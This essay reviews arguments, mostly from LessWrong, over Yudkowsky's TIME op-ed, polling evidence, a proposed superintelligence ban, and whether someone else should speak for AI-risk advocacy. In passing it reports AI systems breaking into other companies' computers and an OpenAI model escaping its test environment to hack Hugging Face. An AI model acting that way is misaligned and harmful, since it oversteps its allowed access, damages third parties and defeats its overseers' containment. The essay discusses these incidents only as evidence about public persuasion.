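Most of these arguments depend on how outsiders reacted, and the commenters had little evidence about that. One asserted that polls showed the general public was much more worried about AGI than technology enthusiasts were, and that even Yudkowsky's proposal might win a vote easily. Asked for sources, the commenter produced a Monmouth University poll from February 2023 and a 2017 Pew survey on automation, then found the survey they had probably been thinking of and admitted that its data were "more ambiguous or self-contradictory". All of these polls predate the op-ed, and unease about AI or support for some regulation doesn't show how people would vote on airstrikes. The person who had asked for sources had even less evidence, only impressions from Hacker News and one conversation with a sister about an AI apocalypse.

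Within days of the op-ed, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked at a White House briefing about its assessment that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. Supporters were delighted that the question had been raised at the White House. Another commenter thought the exchange was typical of how public discussion treated alignment as unserious and overblown. The briefing shows that the op-ed got attention, which even its critics had expected.

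The closest thing to a test came from a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who sent the article to four friends outside AI, effective altruism and the San Francisco Bay Area. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took seriously that experts thought it possible and favoured slowing down drastically. Another already found it intuitive that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving was dangerous. This friend wanted safeguards, but thought the article was overwrought and its argument skipped some steps. The reader acknowledged that the four were not typical of TIME's audience. They had also received the article from a friend who wanted their opinion, a more favourable introduction than most readers had.

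Even so, the first friend's answer is relevant to the argument about hedging. Yudkowsky argues in only a few lines that a superhuman AI would kill people because it would not care about them and could use their atoms for something else. That did not convince this friend, who relied on what experts believe instead. For a reader like that, it matters most that the piece accurately describes how far experts agree with Yudkowsky.

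### A ban reaches Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took up part of what Yudkowsky had asked for. On 3 September they announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, when it still had no number (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

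Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly enough to include AI that only matches people across a wide range of tasks. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. For the rest of the world, it proposes international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, whereas Yudkowsky had been prepared to use bombers.

Nothing in the announcement connects the bill with the op-ed. Sanders and Casar cited recent events as their reason, including admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. That fits the prediction of the LessWrong user who expected alarming AI behaviour to persuade more people than a call for a treaty would. Yudkowsky's article may have made the idea of a ban more familiar, but the large advances in AI over the three and a half years since then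 may have done so too.

The bill is evidence against the fear that he had made the whole idea unmentionable. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed it, including a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. In 2023, that opinion had reportedly sounded unhinged inside one leading lab. But the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and nobody can tell whether it would have come sooner, or with wider support, if the op-ed had not mentioned airstrikes.

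## Whether someone else should be the public face

Some LessWrong users agreed with Yudkowsky's message and with taking it to the public, but wanted someone else to deliver it. They have a good case if four things are true: audiences judge a claim partly by who is making it, Yudkowsky puts off people whose support the cause needs, someone else could make the same case better, and that person would get a hearing once he withdrew. If that person didn't get a hearing, the public would hear one fewer warning.

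### How much the speaker matters

Yudkowsky's name draws attention to an argument among people who already admire him, but it can discourage others from reading it. Garfinkel, who thought people relied on Yudkowsky too much, wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that he couldn't imagine a similar post by someone else having nearly as much impact as "Death with Dignity". The LessWrong user k64 recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to people and found that their opinion of Yudkowsky affected whether they would read it.

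Famous names don't persuade everyone either. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as the reason to worry about catastrophe. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was much more persuasive. Engagious changed other parts of the script too, so the tests don't isolate the effect of dropping the names. But if Musk couldn't win over conservatives, a more respectable substitute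 for Yudkowsky might not either.

### Whether he puts people off

One commenter on "Death with Dignity" called Yudkowsky "frankly terrible at PR". Defenders argued that far fewer people would believe there was a problem without him, and that his supporters like him enough to fund his institute and others he inspired. One defender suspected that those who dislike him are mostly people already set on a path he is telling them to leave, but admitted that this view came from personal experience and was probably biased.

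A commenter replied that their brother, whom they respected, had decided not to worry about AGI because of Yudkowsky. The brother considered Yudkowsky alarmist and "culty". His main examples were Yudkowsky's secrecy about some role-playing experiments, in which Yudkowsky had played an AI persuading someone to release it, and Roko's basilisk, a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it. The brother concluded that neither the community nor its arguments deserved his time. Better delivery would not have helped much, since he was reacting to Yudkowsky's history and the people around him. He might have reacted the same way to a new spokesman from the same circle.

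Yudkowsky could easily have recruited many people and repelled many others, but the second group matters more now. A research institute can do well with a few hundred devoted readers, so some commenters in 2010 could reasonably prefer a few strong allies to many lukewarm ones. MIRI now wants an international treaty, which requires the lukewarm ones too. Another commenter under "Death with Dignity" thought Yudkowsky was one of the best people they had seen at capturing attention but terrible at getting others to do what he wanted, and called Altman a genius at the latter.

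The complaints grew after Yudkowsky's podcast interviews of early 2023. One viewer of his interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, was indignant at his hurt tone when he talked about humanity's failure to respond. The viewer had seen only the closing clips, and after watching more of the interview withdrew most of the criticism but still objected to that passage. In another interview, Yudkowsky spent four hours answering the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's reasons for thinking AI might not kill everyone. One LessWrong reader searched the transcript for new arguments, came away exasperated, and wished Yudkowsky had used the time to write a paper with definitions and references that others could cite and attack.

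His interview with Lex Fridman, whose podcast reaches millions, caused a longer argument. One critic gave him about four out of ten and couldn't understand why he had brought no notes, quotations or prepared analogies. The critic thought he seemed arrogant and anxious to a newcomer. A defender thought he came across as odd but transparently sincere, and quoted some of the top Reddit comments, which were mostly favourable and kinder than those on Fridman's interview with Altman. The critic replied by citing a hostile tweet that had 50,000 views. The defender conceded that the comments were weak evidence of what Fridman's audience thought. The tweet was weak evidence too.

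One commenter, who had entered the field because of Yudkowsky, thought his TED talk was much better than his other appearances but "still terrible". The commenter argued that Yudkowsky's manner is polarizing because it makes people want to disagree with him, so they look for counterarguments and become attached to the ones they find. The commenter warned that governments would do nothing if half the experts came to oppose regulation partly out of irritation, and concluded that Yudkowsky should improve quickly or step aside.

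One reply pointed out that the TED audience had laughed uncomfortably but then given Yudkowsky an enthusiastic standing ovation. The commenter thought people had responded to a man who spoke bluntly and plainly wasn't seeking status, whereas a polished speaker might have seemed to want something from them. The critic called this an excellent point and noticed that the talk had lacked the condescension of Yudkowsky's other appearances. Perhaps condescension was the whole problem. If so, a short, rehearsed talk had already solved it, and only his conversations needed work.

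Someone else asked whether the critic had a control, some way to tell what the reaction would have been without Yudkowsky's manner. The critic had none, but had noticed that hostile commentators often quoted Yudkowsky with obvious anger and didn't seem to do this with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark or Stephen Hawking. The critic granted that Yudkowsky was also the loudest voice. Yudkowsky was also making a more extreme claim than the others, so the anger could have come from what he said, how often people heard it, or how he said it.

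Critics had a stronger case after Yudkowsky's 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. Klein suggested that companies can already get AI systems to do roughly what people want, and can keep correcting the systems as they improve. Several LessWrong listeners who disagreed with Klein still thought he argued better, because Yudkowsky moved to analogies, often from evolution, without answering him clearly. One thought Yudkowsky did better than in similar earlier appearances until about halfway through, when he seemed too disdainful of Klein's suggestion to engage with it. Another said a friend who liked Klein's show got lost. A third thought Yudkowsky did better on longer podcasts, where he had time to find out what the interviewer was missing. MIRI, however, listed the interview among its favourites of the year for content.

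A commenter in another thread agreed that Yudkowsky's earlier advocacy had often been counterproductive but called a later appearance on Robinson Erhardt's podcast "a major improvement". The commenter had studied the subject for more than a year and still couldn't get it across to friends in a university IT faculty, so some of the confusion may come from the subject rather than from Yudkowsky.

The best available measurement is of his writing. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, asked Americans about human extinction before and after they read or watched one of seven news items, with 50 people assigned to each. After reading Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed, 48% showed greater awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction. Television interviews with Stuart Russell and the psychologist Gary Marcus had the same result, and a piece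 from *The Economist* reached 52%, a difference of two people. The op-ed also raised people's estimates of the chance of extinction the most, by an average of 11 percentage points. A milder TIME article by Barten and Yampolskiy raised them by about 4, so trust in the magazine can't explain the gap.

The groups were small, the survey had no control group, and participants answered immediately after reading. The survey also left out the AI researchers and officials Yudkowsky is most often accused of alienating. Still, it counts against the idea that his writing puts off ordinary readers. To test him as a speaker, researchers would have to randomly assign listeners to hear the same words from him or from somebody else. No known study from 2025 or 2026 does this.

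### Who could replace him

One critic of the Fridman interview suggested Robert Miles (who makes videos about AI safety), Connor Leahy (who runs an AI company), the interviewer Michaël Trazzi, or even Paul Christiano, and thought any of them would have prepared better. A commenter on the TED talk thought Miles and Leahy lacked screen presence, as Yudkowsky did, and wanted a documentary with a narrator in the style of David Attenborough. Others proposed popular science educators or charismatic political figures, though someone objected that political figures had helped polarize climate change. Someone also suggested sending one speaker to conservative talk shows and another to liberal ones at the same time, so that neither side could claim the issue.

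Several of these people would not have delivered the same message. Christiano had publicly argued that Yudkowsky was far too sure of disaster. Even when Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, he said only that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. This is a reason to prefer these speakers for someone who thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident, but someone who agrees with him would be giving up part of the message to get a more acceptable messenger.

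Soares avoids this difficulty, since he co-wrote the book and makes the same argument. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard, where Soares gave a talk and then discussed objections raised by Kestin, a physicist there. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 51% to 57%. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

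So Soares can persuade newcomers in person. But his listeners had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they were already far more worried than the public. Soares also helped write the study, which had no control group and no second speaker, so it can't show that he did better than Yudkowsky would have in the same room.

A new speaker might also face some of the resistance that Yudkowsky does. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people avoid messages that remind them of their own deaths. If that is right, people who resist Yudkowsky are reacting partly to being told that everyone will die, and they would react the same way to that message from someone else.

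Some users rejected the idea of a single public face. One reply to *Please Be Serious*, a 2026 post asking Yudkowsky to stop appearing in public, compared him with Richard Stallman, the famously eccentric founder of the free software movement. Conventionally respectable advocates spoke for that movement alongside Stallman. They could reach people who trust a business suit, while he attracted outsiders they would have missed. The commenter had "no love for Yudkowsky" but thought the outsiders he had gathered were unusually good at spreading his ideas. The post's author answered that few people understand AI safety, so the effort should go into reaching the general public rather than a niche of "steam punk enthusiasts".

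Stallman's example shows that a movement can survive an eccentric founder, but not that he helped it more than he hurt it. The comparison also works only if audiences hear the respectable speakers too and don't assume the eccentric one represents everybody.

### Whether anyone would hear them

In 2023 Yudkowsky's fame brought opportunities that MIRI couldn't pass on to just anyone. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the TIME op-ed was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. Howe, a writer at MIRI, recalled in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that journalists and podcasters wanted more interviews in 2023 than the institute could supply, especially with Yudkowsky. If he had refused them all, some might have invited Soares, and others might have dropped the subject. To get around this, one critic sensibly suggested that Yudkowsky use his standing with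 Fridman to get a better speaker invited.

Yudkowsky's defenders also asked who else would have made the case. Plenty of people had warned about AI before the op-ed, but one LessWrong commenter, who preferred technical work to a ban, thought it shouldn't have taken a semi-outsider to forcefully propose one. Another wrote that Yudkowsky had become the movement's chief writer because he kept writing things down clearly and others didn't, not because a committee had appointed him, and that he had spent years looking for a successor.

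By 2026 this defence had become much weaker. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, supported him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. MIRI itself linked the start of a "global conversation" to Coxon's resignation, calls from AI executives and employees for a possible slowdown, and incidents of AI systems going rogue. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tentatively credited the recent growth in awareness to advancing AI, similar incidents, and the resulting press attention.

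Coxon and Hubinger were heard without anyone silencing Yudkowsky. That is good for people who want other spokespeople, but it removes one reason for asking him to step aside. Insiders also have their own credibility problem. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that many people took Hubinger's statement for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Yudkowsky is harder to accuse of promoting an AI company.

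Safety groups have also reached large audiences by sponsoring established YouTube creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that one organisation's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber had drawn 1.6 million. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. View counts don't measure persuasion, but these suggest that a speaker with an existing audience would not need to replace Yudkowsky to reach the public.

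### Yudkowsky's answer and MIRI's plan

In late 2025, while MIRI was raising money for its communications work, k64 asked on LessWrong whether Yudkowsky's abrasive remarks were part of a strategy. k64 admired his writing and had come to think that "Death with Dignity" had probably done more good than harm, though k64 had found it discouraging. k64 found other comments harder to defend, such as one on the Effective Altruism Forum that k64 remembered as comparing some effective altruists' intelligence to a houseplant's because it took ChatGPT's release for them to accept that AGI might be near.

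Yudkowsky replied that k64 had misquoted him. Someone had asked whether people deserved credit for predicting in 2025 that AGI was less than thirty years away, and he had answered that such a prediction only showed more intelligence than a potted plant. He added that if k64 couldn't see the difference, an AI model could explain it. k64 accepted the correction but found the suggestion about the AI model insulting as well.

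Yudkowsky said the main plan was for other people to talk to the audiences he offends, and that there might be some benefit in having one person say things straight. He wrote that being very polite about the house burning down "wasn't working", and that being less polite might not work either but took less time. He said people couldn't choose to keep hearing from a polite Yudkowsky, because he would just stop talking. When another user asked why he couldn't learn to be less abrasive, given that public communication was now MIRI's purpose, he answered that he had already tried and had no reason to expect more from "the 13th try".

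His account of the plan mostly agrees with MIRI's. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it was not particularly trying to increase his fame or reach, "quite the opposite", and might invest heavily in another spokesperson if it found the right one. It wanted someone who communicates superbly, uses only valid arguments and shares its view of AI, but found that few people do all three. Howe later called the role "especially tough" to fill.

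In 2025 MIRI did something closer to the reverse. It built its work around the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who both made many appearances, and Yudkowsky spoke to the kind of general audience that he told k64 others were meant to address. That December, MIRI reported that Soares, its governance researchers and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had done most of the talking to policymakers behind the scenes. For 2026 it planned to help people outside the institute warn their own audiences. It advertised for staff to work with YouTubers and influencers, adding that a national media figure worth $500,000 a year should get in touch. The media highlights in MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), published that June, name only Soares and Bourgon as speakers.

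The plan doesn't justify the potted-plant remark, however. MIRI defends bluntness by arguing that watered-down warnings won't produce drastic action and that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them. Those are reasons to say plainly that AI may kill everyone, not to belittle people who are slow to agree. One commenter said that other prominent rationalists also snap at people online, but that Yudkowsky is unusual in insulting his allies. Others replied that he doesn't regard effective altruists as allies, or that some people may deserve public contempt. A more practical defence was that reminding people of his correct predictions might get them to take his next ones seriously, but he could do that without the insults. k64 ended with much the same view, accepting Yudkowsky's strong rhetoric except when he used it to raise his own status or lower someone else's.

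### "Please Be Serious"

*Please Be Serious*, the post that asked Yudkowsky to stop appearing in public, responded to a 2026 episode of the podcast Doom Debates. Someone calling himself an AI lab director had offered Yudkowsky $10,000 to debate him anonymously, and then interrupted, shouted and swore. Yudkowsky wore a steampunk outfit. The post granted that Yudkowsky may have looked sane by comparison, but argued that well-known people protect their reputations partly by choosing whom they appear with. It also argued that he lacked the credentials or charisma to make up for odd clothes, and that each appearance hurt the cause. It asked him to keep writing and leave the speaking to someone like Soares.

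Several commenters agreed that debating an anonymous opponent was probably a mistake, but they were less worried about Yudkowsky's clothes. One pointed out that the video had only about 17,000 views, and another suspected that people are tired of polished professionals. The author, who came from Florida, replied that people there would find the outfit absurd and distracting, and that opponents could use the video long afterwards to portray Yudkowsky as a grifter. Yudkowsky had written that if his appearance ever seemed to make the difference between life and death, he might change it, but would more likely withdraw from public view.

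Yudkowsky's main defender considered him a good speaker and thought that founding a prominent nonprofit and writing a well-known book were rarer credentials than a degree. The defender also saw nobody doing a clearly better job. In response, the author cited a poll on a Reddit forum for followers of the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, in which 300 of 571 respondents said people should not take Yudkowsky seriously.

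The defender thought that was a good result for a man with such a surprising and alarming message. The author fairly objected that the poll hadn't measured whether people agreed with Yudkowsky, and that people can take someone seriously while rejecting his conclusion. But the author also called the poll the best evidence of how persuasive Yudkowsky is to a general audience. Harris's followers on Reddit are not a general audience, and the ones who voted chose to do so. The poll also didn't cover Soares or anyone else, so it can't show that a different speaker would have done better. The April 2023 survey of Americans at least drew on a wider public and compared several warnings. It found that Yudkowsky's writing worked about as well as other people's interviews, which fits the author's advice that he should keep writing, but it didn't test his speaking.
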